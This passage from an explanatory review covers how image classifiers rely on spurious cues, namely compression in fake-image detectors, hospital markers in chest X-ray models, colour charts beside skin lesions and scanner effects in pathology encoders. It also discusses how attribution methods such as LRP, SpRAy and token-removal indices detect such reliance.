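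When the researchers compressed the generated pictures, detectors trained on GenImage increasingly classified them as real. A detector trained on pictures from the generator BigGAN classified all of them as real at quality 95. This might also happen because compression destroys the traces that detectors use to recognise generated pictures. The researchers therefore compressed previously uncompressed photographs of real faces, which have no such traces.

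| Format of the real photographs | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG, no compression | 80.45% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.84% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.93% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The faces did not become more real between the rows, so the detector must have relied on the compression itself. This shows reliance much more clearly than the small natural effects in ImageNet classifiers do, and nobody had planted the cue.

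Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detector on real pictures of quality 96 and generated pictures compressed to the same quality. On test pictures of quality 95 from all the generators, average accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. Size was another spurious cue. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, while photographs vary in size, so shrinking them all to 224 pixels leaves different traces. Matching both compression and size raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across generators from 71.7% to 82.7%, though it reduced the training set from about 320,000 pictures to 75,000.

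In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) tested whether reversing the cue would also reverse the errors. They trained detectors on 800 real and 800 generated pictures, compressing either only the real ones or only the generated ones. Each detector scores pictures from 0 (real) to 1 (generated), and the researchers recorded the average change in score after further compression at several quality levels.

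| Compression in training | Change for real pictures | Change for generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only on real pictures | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only on generated pictures | +0.62 | +0.25 |

The direction of the error depended on which class the researchers had compressed. Ricker and colleagues distinguish this bias from a lack of robustness, in which compression hides the evidence and pushes the scores of both classes towards the middle. They point out that an ordinary accuracy test on compressed pictures would give similar results for the two biased detectors, even though the detectors make opposite mistakes. Common kinds of processing also strongly affected several of the six recently published detectors they tested.

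A detector of AI-generated images can't ignore fine detail as a horse classifier can, because the traces left by a generator are themselves faint patterns in the pixels. Developers therefore have to remove differences in processing between real and generated images from the data. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) does this in its tests by using a dataset that stores both classes without compression and a version of GenImage in which both classes are similarly compressed.

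Later evaluations have the same problem. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a test collection in which all the real pictures share one quantisation table and all the generated ones share another, so a program could separate them from the file header alone. One detector scored an AUROC of 0.9961 on this collection, and it is impossible to tell how much of that came from compression. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), compressing GenImage pictures to quality 50 seemed to improve one detector. Saving both classes at quality 95 beforehand halved this improvement, and pictures from BigGAN accounted for nearly all of the rest.

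The same difference in format may affect a finding by Stojnić and colleagues. They report that their ResNet-50s trained with strongly linked compression detected generated pictures better than the ordinary one did, and conclude that attention to low-level detail helps with this task. Their test follows a design by Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues, whose dataset Grommelt and colleagues list as having JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. If Stojnić and colleagues used those files unchanged, a network that recognises compression well would have done better for that reason alone.

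### Is there similar evidence for colour casts?

Incorrect white balance makes classifiers less accurate. Afifi and Brown simulated ten white-balance errors and styles on ImageNet's test pictures, and the accuracy of six networks fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points. The loss was smaller in a more realistic test, for which they developed 518 unprocessed sensor images with different white-balance settings in photo software. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with other settings. After training on pictures with simulated errors, it scored 79.9% with automatic white balance and 78.8% with other settings.

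These losses are to be expected if colour is partly a core feature and the networks have seldom seen it distorted. They don't show that the networks had linked a cast to a class. Afifi and Brown note that people often throw away pictures with strong casts, so web collections contain few of them. A network trained on such a collection has little chance to learn that an orange cast indicates a kitchen. It does learn that rapeseed is yellow, and a blue cast removes that evidence.

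Overall colour is associated with the label in PlantVillage, a dataset of 54,305 photographs of single leaves in 38 classes of plant and disease. People photographed the leaves outdoors on grey or black backgrounds, on sunny or cloudy days. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, kept eight pixels of each picture, from the corners and the middles of the sides, which usually show only background. A simple classifier predicted the class from these pixels with 49.0% accuracy, while guessing at random would give 2.6% and always naming the largest class about 10%. On handwritten digits, which have a uniform background, the same method gave 11.7%, compared with 10% for guessing.

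The likely explanation is that people photographed the leaves of each class in batches, against the same background and in the same light. The eight pixels reflect the colour of both the background and the light, so the result doesn't isolate white balance or any other single cause. It also doesn't show that deep networks trained on the full pictures use this cue. Noyan cites an earlier network that scored 99% on PlantVillage and 31% on leaf pictures from elsewhere, but the drop could be due to the cue or to the unfamiliar settings of the new pictures. Removing the backgrounds lowered that network's score by less than one point, so its high score didn't depend on them. But the light also falls on the leaf, so removing the background doesn't remove the association between light and class.

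## How do text and colour artefacts mislead classifiers of medical images?

Hospitals sort the patients they photograph by illness, much as the photographers behind PlantVillage sorted leaves. Patients too ill to reach the radiology department get an X-ray in bed from a portable machine, and doctors may outline a suspicious mole in ink. These choices leave traces in the image that predict the diagnosis.

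Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found an example within one hospital system, Mount Sinai in New York, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers. The archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted brightness, so that air looked white, and with distinctive text about the side of the body and the portable scanner. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the department was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the inversion and the text only when they inspected the images by eye.

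Scarce data make the problem worse. When a disease is new or rare, developers may take the positive cases from one source and the negative cases from another, so any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's signature

Zech and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University's network. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, since most of its X-rays were portable scans of inpatients. Its pneumonia labels were also broader, because the program that extracted them from radiologists' reports included cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

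In the Mount Sinai and NIH collections together, 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it come from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray as likelier to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray therefore has an AUROC of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance.

A convolutional network trained on both collections scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on those from Indiana. The gap arises because the first score is inflated. The same network scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, where identifying the hospital doesn't help. Networks trained on just one of the collections scored 0.756 and 0.725 at Indiana, so pooling the data didn't visibly lower the score there.

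Zech and colleagues then caused the harm deliberately. They built five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two sources. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% in every cohort and varied only how the cases were split between the sources.

| Pneumonia at the NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUROC on new X-rays from both | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
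| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on images from the same source as its training data and generally lower on images from elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, and the trend across the rows is more convincing than any single row.

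This study shows that a pneumonia network can exploit which hospital an X-ray came from, but not that the network used the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. The attribution maps that highlight the token come from a second network, which Zech and colleagues trained to name the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays. The token strongly influenced its answers but was only one of many ways to recognise the hospital. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH picture were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Image processing or compression could leave such a signature everywhere in the picture. The token is still the part of the study that people retell most often. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022), for example, describes a pneumonia detector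 that relied on hospital watermarks instead of the lungs.

### Markers in COVID-19 detectors

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides better evidence about markers. Early in the pandemic, several teams published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a detector from the same kind of data. The negative X-rays were the NIH's 112,120 images, and the positive ones came from a public repository of 408 images gathered from scientific papers and websites. A second dataset, meant to be fairer, came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, although its negatives were from one hospital and its positives from several.

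Networks trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same dataset. DeGrave and colleagues report that this fell to 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which one was used for training, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over chance. Simpler models had the same gap. The original network still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so labelling differences alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

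Attribution maps often highlighted the arrows that authors had drawn on published figures and the letters that mark left and right, which differ in style between the sources. The researchers tested the letters directly by swapping them between one positive and one negative X-ray.

| X-ray | Log-odds of COVID-19 with its own marker | With the other marker |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 (about one in a million) | −0.01 (about 50%) |
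| Positive | 10.00 (99.995%) | 4.37 (98.8%) |

They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative picture's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive picture's score by as much. The marker changed the log-odds by almost 14 on one picture, far more than the 5.3 that corresponds to a tag 200 times as common in one class as in the others. But the marker alone didn't decide either case, and the test used only one pair of X-rays.

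A broader check used two image generators, one trained to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. They often added or removed markers and annotations, and the detectors' predictions reliably changed on the altered images. The generators also made the lungs look more or less cloudy. Cloudiness is a real sign of the disease, so a network trained on these data could learn signs of illness along with the markers.

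Testing a classifier at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. For instance, the COVID-19 detectors responded to the position of the patient's shoulders, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is a reasonable guess, but they measured only the half of the performance that disappeared in external testing, and how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts is unknown.

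These collections contained cues other than markers. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested COVID-19 datasets with networks that each detect one kind of cue. In COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, image sharpness and contrast helped separate positive from negative X-rays. Three datasets curated by medical professionals had no link between these properties and the diagnosis. One of the three, BIMCV, supplied the positive X-rays for the Spanish dataset above, whose negatives came from a different collection. Combining a dataset with another can introduce a cue that it didn't have by itself.

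### Symbols stamped on X-rays

In all these studies the hospital, the marker and the patients changed together. Palepu and Beam avoided this by adding their own symbols to the X-rays. They assigned a symbol to each of five findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Each training X-ray had an 81% chance of getting the symbols for the findings it had, a 9% chance of getting the symbols for those it didn't have, and a 10% chance of getting none.

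They trained one ResNet-50 on the labels and another to match X-rays with radiologists' reports, as in CLIP. They then trained each a little further on clean X-rays, a random 1% of a second collection. The table shows the average AUROC over the five findings on 234 test X-rays.

| Training | No symbols | Symbol on positive X-rays | Symbol on negative X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, clean X-rays only | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
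| Labels, X-rays with symbols | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| The same, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, X-rays with symbols | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| The same, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

On X-rays without symbols, the label-trained network performed as well as the one trained without symbols. It had learned to use features of the lungs, and a test on clean images would have revealed no problem. But when the symbol indicated the wrong diagnosis, the network ranked almost every healthy patient as more likely to be sick than every patient who was sick.

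The data justify some of this reliance. A symbol is nine times as common on X-rays with its finding as on those without it, and a missing symbol is evidence against the finding. Together, these two signals outweigh any lung evidence weaker than about 43 to 1. A rough calculation suggests that an ideal predictor would score about 0.3 in the last column, assuming the evidence from the lungs is normally distributed. The network scored only 0.001, so it gave the symbols far more weight than the data justified.

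Palepu and Beam conclude that training on reports reduces reliance on the symbols. The matching task did not prevent the shortcut, since 0.165 is still well below chance, but further training on clean X-rays undid much more of it than in the label-trained network. Palepu and Beam suggest that a report contains more detail than five labels, so a symbol accounts for less of it. It may also have helped that the report-trained network got a new final layer for the clean X-rays, while the label-trained one kept the layer that had learned to rely on the symbols.

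This is compatible with the finding that caption-trained models are the most easily misled by words. Those models learned to read because captions often repeat the text in a picture, whereas no radiologist's report mentions an invented symbol.

### Colour charts and rulers beside moles

In the ISIC archive of skin pictures, coloured calibration charts appear with nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. The charts are objects lying on the skin, not distortions of its colour, but a network can use them in the same way as a colour cast.

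These artefacts are hard to notice from test scores. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained the same network with and without the pictures that contain charts. Its AUROC on the full test set was 0.93 both times. On test pictures without charts, it was 0.87 when the training data included charts and 0.88 when it didn't. Penalising the network during training for giving the charts any importance raised the AUROC only to 0.94 on the full test set and 0.89 on pictures without charts.

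Nauta and colleagues pasted charts into 361 malignant test pictures, leaving out any in which the chart would have covered part of the lesion. The share of cancers that the network detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. When they painted skin colour over the same areas instead, the network's scores hardly changed, so the chart itself caused the drop, not the loss of the skin it hid.

Removing charts had a smaller effect. After Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the charts in benign pictures, the network still classified 78.8% of them as benign, down from 99.9%. They suspect that the charts tend to appear beside moles that are clearly harmless anyway. A network can thus do fairly well without the chart but still rely on it when the lesion indicates a different diagnosis, as the X-ray network did with the symbols.

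The learned link between charts and benign moles may not explain all the missed cancers. A network retrained on pictures with every chart painted over also lost accuracy when charts appeared beside cancers, falling from 83.9% to 51.2%. It had no charts in its training data, so it can't have learned the link. Perhaps any bright, unfamiliar disc disrupts its classification. Subtracting this drop from the first network's drop would not isolate the effect of the shortcut, because charts were common in the first network's training data.

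Ruler marks, by contrast, are more common beside malignant lesions in this archive, and painting over the ruler lowered the network's estimate of cancer in a few pictures. Julia Winkler's team found that surgeons' ink has a similar effect.

### Stain and scanner colour in tissue slides

Tissue on a pathologist's slide has almost no colour until a laboratory dyes it, usually with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the dye recipe, the thickness of the slice and the scanner, so the laboratory affects the colour of everything on the slide, including the tumour.

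Most recent tissue classifiers start from a pathology foundation model, an encoder trained on very large numbers of slide pictures, usually without labels. The variety of these pictures does not reliably teach the encoder to disregard the stain and other differences between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such encoders by finding, for a given picture, the 50 others with the most similar output. Virchow2 was the only encoder for which these neighbours depended more on the type of cancer than on the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that, for all but one of the ten, a classifier could identify the hospital from the encoder's output with 93% to 99% accuracy, and that the errors in diagnosis came from similar pictures from the same hospital.

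A larger test, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), found the same pattern, with robustness deficits in all 20 encoders. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that their scores on a revised index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 would be full robustness. Encoders trained on more data tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69.

A hospital's signature could include its patients and surgical habits as well as its colours, but evidence suggests that the scanner is a source. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, grouped lymph-node pictures from five Dutch hospitals by the output of Phikon-v2, one of the weaker encoders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched the hospitals at 0.46 and the presence of cancer at 0.00. Pictures from the three hospitals that used the same scanner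 model overlapped, while those from the other two, which each used a different model, stayed separate.

Rescanning is a cleaner test because the tissue stays the same. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025), the output of four of five encoders visibly grouped slides by scanner instead of by specimen, and measurements showed that the fifth was affected too. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, also found that the same tissue produced different output across five scanners. Their correction, which estimates the shift from other regions of the slide, closed only 16% to 39% of the distance between those outputs.

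An encoder can record the scanner, as it can JPEG settings, without a classifier relying on it, so a diagnosis need not go wrong. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested whether classifiers do rely on such information. For each of four tasks in skin, breast and lung cancer, they took slides from two hospitals and built training sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis, measured by Cramér's V, rose in five steps from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each diagnosis came from one hospital only). The number of slides stayed the same, and hospital and diagnosis were always unrelated in the test slides.

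Accuracy fell as the link grew stronger, by a lot in most combinations of encoder and task. Classifiers built on CONCH, the best of six encoders, had a balanced accuracy of 85.0%, averaged over the whole range of link strengths and all four tasks. Those built on KAIKO, the worst, averaged 67.3%, where guessing gives 50%. An encoder can have a low average because it is easily misled or because it is poor at the task to begin with. ComBat, a standard statistical correction for differences between hospitals, lowered the score in 34 of 48 cases.

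CONCH and the runner-up, KEEP, are also the two encoders trained with text. This is consistent with Palepu and Beam's result for X-rays, but not with the results for photographs, where caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive to compression and cameras. Two encoders are too few to settle the question, and KEEP scored barely above chance on one of the breast cancer tasks.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study of soft-tissue tumours, varied the stain and scanner under controlled conditions and reported more encouraging results. Several of its seven models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This is compatible with the tests by Carretero and colleagues, in which compression did little harm to the classification of photographs unless it was linked to the classes.

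A new scanner can cause mistakes that don't show up in AUROC, a common measure of classifier performance. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) summarises tests on rescanned slides in which classifiers of dividing cells kept nearly the same AUROC while their probabilities shifted. The classifiers still ranked the cells about as well, but a laboratory that flags every cell above a fixed probability would flag more or fewer cells than before.

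### When a mark carries clinical information

Some of these marks reflect the patient's condition. A patient who gets a portable scan was probably too weak to walk, and such patients have pneumonia more often. Radiologists also use this kind of information when they read an X-ray together with the patient's history. Unlike the link between disease and the style of a letter "L", the link between portable scanners and severe illness may hold at most hospitals, so a classifier that uses portable scans as a signal could also do well in tests at other hospitals.

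Using the mark can still be a fault, partly because the doctor already knows where the patient is. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia were 1.4 times as high for patients on a ward as for those in the emergency department. Suppose that a classifier raises its odds by this factor when it detects the ward's scanner, and that the doctor takes the rise as evidence from the lungs. For a ward patient whose lungs show no evidence for or against pneumonia, the doctor would start at 41%, which already accounts for the ward, then count the ward again and arrive at 50%.

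Artefacts can also mislead a classifier because of when they appear. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs in the NIH collection show one. Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier trained to look for tubes could miss patients in an emergency department, who don't have one yet. Ink around a mole has the same defect, since it is most reliable as a signal when a doctor has already noticed the problem and the classifier's diagnosis is less needed.

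A hospital that wants its classifier to use the ward can enter it as a separate input. The doctor then knows that the score takes the ward into account, and buying a different scanner doesn't change that input.

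## How can one tell that a trained model relies on an artefact?

If tags often appear with horses in the training data, a classifier could have learned to use the tag, but this doesn't show that it did. An attribution map that highlights the tag suggests that the classifier uses it. The strongest evidence comes from adding or removing the tag while keeping the rest of the picture the same. If the classifier's score for "horse" then changes, the tag caused the change.

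Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this test into a number, the spurious score. They take pictures that lack the artefact and that the model doesn't assign to the artefact's class $j$, add the artefact, and count how often the model now answers $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(h(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; h(x) \neq j\big)$$

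Here $h(x)$ is the model's output for picture $x$, and $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the artefact. They count a model as relying on the artefact if the score is above 0.85 and as normal if it is below 0.1. These limits suit artefacts that researchers plant in every picture of a class. Chinese text raised ResNet-50's probability of "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points on average, so the network would probably score below 0.1 and count as normal, even though it clearly used the text.

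Any edit to an image can change a model's prediction, so the test needs a control, such as swapping random patches of the same size. Covering a region with a blank patch is also risky because of missingness bias, in which the model responds to the patch itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. When Kang and colleagues masked parts of pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, the model mistook a panda for a soccer ball and a corgi for a doormat.

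One can compare how well a model does on existing pictures with and without the artefact. This requires no editing, but the two groups may differ in other ways. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the tag made little difference to the deep network's results. Comparing pictures with and without hurdles suggested that the deep network used the hurdles, but its attribution maps highlighted the horse and rider. Horses at hurdles are usually in mid-jump, so the pose may have made the difference.

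### From single maps to SpRAy

Nobody can test an artefact before suspecting it, and attribution maps are a common source of suspicion. Lapuschkin and colleagues made theirs by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's score for a class among the pixels. It starts from the score and works backwards through the layers. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

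$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two earlier units, it passes 4 and 2 back to them. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances add up to the score.

Inspecting thousands of maps by eye is slow. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts them first:

1. Compute an LRP map for every picture of a class.
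2. Shrink the maps to a common size, 20 by 20 values in the PASCAL VOC study.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. The program does this with the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. Each completely separate group adds an eigenvalue of zero, so a few values near zero followed by a jump indicate a few distinct groups.
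5. Inspect pictures and maps from each group and work out what the model was using.

Only the last step needs a person. SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's maps for horse pictures. Two of the groups contained the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The deep network's maps formed a single group. Clustering the photographs themselves didn't reveal the tag, because they grouped by scene and colour.

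The blue padding around aeroplanes is the better demonstration, because nobody had suspected it even after inspecting the deep network's maps for all 20 classes. SpRAy separated the aeroplane maps into distinct groups, which led the researchers to the padding. SpRAy probably works less well for a watermark that appears in a different place each time, because the shrunken maps would have little in common.

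### Removing one token at a time

Kang and colleagues avoid blank patches by using a property of vision transformers, which can process a picture with some of its tokens missing. They remove one of the 196 tokens, run the model again, and record how far its confidence in the correct class falls:

$$\Delta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the confidence for the whole picture and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ the confidence without token $k$. Repeating this for every token gives a map of their influence. The researchers then use ImageNet's bounding boxes, rectangles that people drew around the objects, to divide the tokens into those inside the box and those outside. Two Token Spuriosity Indices compare the groups, one by the average influence and one by the maximum:

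$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{mean of } \Delta_k \text{ inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{max of } \Delta_k \text{ outside}}{\text{max of } \Delta_k \text{ inside}}$$

A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence than the object. Suppose a box contains 50 tokens with an average influence of 0.004 and a maximum of 0.02. Of the 146 tokens outside the box, one covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.06, while the others have 0.001 each. The average outside is about 0.0014, so A-TSI is 0.0014/0.004 = 0.35, which gives no sign of a problem. M-TSI is 0.06/0.02 = 3, because the many unimportant tokens lower the average but not the maximum.

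The researchers tested three transformers of the same design on ImageNet's validation pictures. One was trained with labels, and the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without them. DINO learned to match its outputs for different crops of the same picture, and MAE learned to fill in hidden patches. The table shows average scores for the 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly and the 12,458 that at least one got wrong.

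| Model | M-TSI, all correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on labels | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the surroundings, so the training method matters even when the design stays the same. M-TSI was higher for the harder pictures in all three models, which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that spurious cues contribute to errors. A-TSI supports this only for DINO. Both indices measure confidence in the correct class, so they don't directly show what led a model to a wrong answer.

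In several examples, the most influential tokens covered a watermark instead of the object, and M-TSI was high. These examples show that the method can find watermarks, but not how often ImageNet models rely on them. For the label-trained model, "Granny Smith" had the fourth-highest M-TSI of any class on the harder pictures, at 5.80. The stock agency's logo on the training pictures of this apple could explain the high score, but the score alone isn't enough to identify the logo as the cause.

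Kang and colleagues also trained the three models further to classify invasive breast masses in mammograms from VinDr-Mammo, a public dataset, and compared how much areas inside and outside the breast influenced the models' output. In some images the models relied on breast tissue, while in others they gave weight to areas outside the breast, such as fat tissue in the chest. The latter images warrant closer examination, but the researchers present only selected examples and do not report how often this happened across the dataset.

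The influence map can miss a watermark that covers several tokens. If it covers ten, removing one leaves nine, and the model may still recognise the watermark. Each token then seems unimportant even if the whole watermark determines the model's answer.

### When the box is not the object

Both indices treat everything inside the box as the object and everything outside it as spurious. Among correctly classified pictures, the label-trained model had its highest average M-TSI on "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). A ping-pong ball may fit inside a single token, so a model has to rely partly on the table and players. Pictures of space bars look almost the same as pictures of typewriter keyboards, which are a separate class. In "rapeseed" pictures, some boxes contain a few plants and others contain the whole field. A high score can therefore come from a tiny object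 or an inconsistently drawn box, not only from a spurious cue.

Box size also affects M-TSI because a small object leaves more than 150 tokens outside the box, and the largest of 150 noisy values tends to exceed the largest of 20.

The opposite error matters more for text. The Chinese watermark on ImageNet's cartons usually runs across the middle of the picture, where the carton is. Its tokens would count as part of the object, so a model that relied on them could get a misleadingly low score. Exact outlines don't solve this, because the text lies over the carton. For most pictures with such outlines, using them instead of boxes changed the scores by less than 0.05.

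Kang and colleagues had no record of which pictures involved a shortcut, so they compared their index with a second test that added noise to the object or to its surroundings. For 60% to 80% of the 4,375 pictures, depending on the model and index, the two tests agreed on whether the surroundings mattered more than the object. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because each test had only two possible results.

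### Maps that highlight an unused watermark

Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps on networks trained to rely on cues they had chosen. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected arthritis in knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and also trained normal networks that ignored these cues. They measured how closely each network's map for a tagged picture resembled an ideal map highlighting only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The table averages their results for four common kinds of map.

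| Task | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Dog breed | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, so they can help confirm a suspicion about visible text. But they highlighted it almost as strongly when the network did not rely on it, especially in the dog pictures. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

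Adebayo and colleagues simulated someone unaware of the tag by comparing the two networks' maps for pictures without it. For three of the four kinds of map, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps differed, but they couldn't highlight a tag that wasn't there. This test is harsh because a random split usually leaves some tagged pictures in the test set. SpRAy found an unsuspected cue in such a set.

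Explanations also gave people only limited help in judging faulty classifiers in a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without a warning about possible spurious cues, people who saw any of three kinds of explanation gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw only the predictions. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for explanations that test how much a concept named in advance affects the classifier's answer, but stayed at 3 for attribution maps.

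Clark and colleagues found the same false alarms in their cat and dog networks. They divided the average importance of the watermark area by that of the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 with a watermark and about 1 without. This held for networks that had learned the watermark as a sign of a dog, networks trained with it equally on both animals, and networks trained without it. Across five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio. Whether the watermark was tied to dogs or balanced between the animals in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also highlighted the watermark.

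Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect how much a region stands out in a picture. Their measure ignores whether a region counted for or against a class, so maps that keep this distinction might do better. The horse photographs are a partial counterexample, because LRP highlighted the tag for the Fisher vector classifier but not for the deep network. The evidence that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag is strong even without the maps, because it comes from removing and inserting the tag.

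### Suppressor variables

A map can also highlight something that a model really uses but that doesn't predict the label. Suppose a classifier has to separate pale moths from dark ones in photographs taken under different lamps. The brightness of the wing depends on the moth and the lamp, while the brightness of the background depends only on the lamp:

$$x_{\text{wing}} = z + \eta, \qquad x_{\text{background}} = \eta, \qquad x_{\text{wing}} - x_{\text{background}} = z$$

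Here $z$ is +1 for a pale moth and −1 for a dark one, and $\eta$ is the lamp's effect. A pale moth under a lamp of strength 3 and a dark moth under a lamp of strength 5 both have a wing value of 4. Subtracting the background gives +1 and −1, so the classifier gets both right. The background alone does not predict whether a moth is pale or dark, but its weight is as large as the wing's.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) use the same equations in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and prove, for a slightly more general case, that many popular attribution methods assign importance to the suppressor. Tests that delete or shuffle an input and measure the loss of accuracy also do this. Removing the tokens of the moth's background could therefore lower a transformer's confidence and raise its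 Token Spuriosity Index, even though the model is using the background sensibly.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that common attribution methods can't diagnose a spurious association, because they can't distinguish an input that is associated with the label from a suppressor, which only helps to correct another input. They mention lighting, weather and objects in front of the target as possible suppressors in photographs. A translucent watermark could be associated with the label, but it could also be a suppressor. If it covers part of a dog, a network may use the lettering to work out what the fur underneath looks like.

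The training data can help show whether a model relies on a watermark that a map highlights. If the watermark is equally common on cats and dogs, it can't be a shortcut to either, however brightly the map highlights it. When Clark and colleagues trained networks on such balanced pictures, the networks were about equally accurate with and without the watermark, so there was no shortcut to correct.

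An edit can also distinguish a shortcut from a useful correction, if it changes everything the artefact would normally change. A brighter lamp raises the wing and background values together, so the moth classifier, which uses the background to correct for lighting, gives the same answer. Brightening only the background would change the answer and make this correction look like a shortcut.

### Why a colour shift is harder to find than text

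Most of these methods need the artefact to have a location, as embedded text does. An attribution map can highlight a tag, a token can contain it, and an investigator who notices it can paste it onto a picture of a car. A colour cast, however, is in all 196 tokens. Removing one token leaves the cast in the other 195, so no single token has much influence. The cast is also as strong inside the object's box as outside it. Even a perfect attribution map would spread the cast's importance over the whole picture, and a person looking at the map might see only that it covers the horse. SpRAy starts from such maps, so it would probably struggle to isolate a colour cast too.

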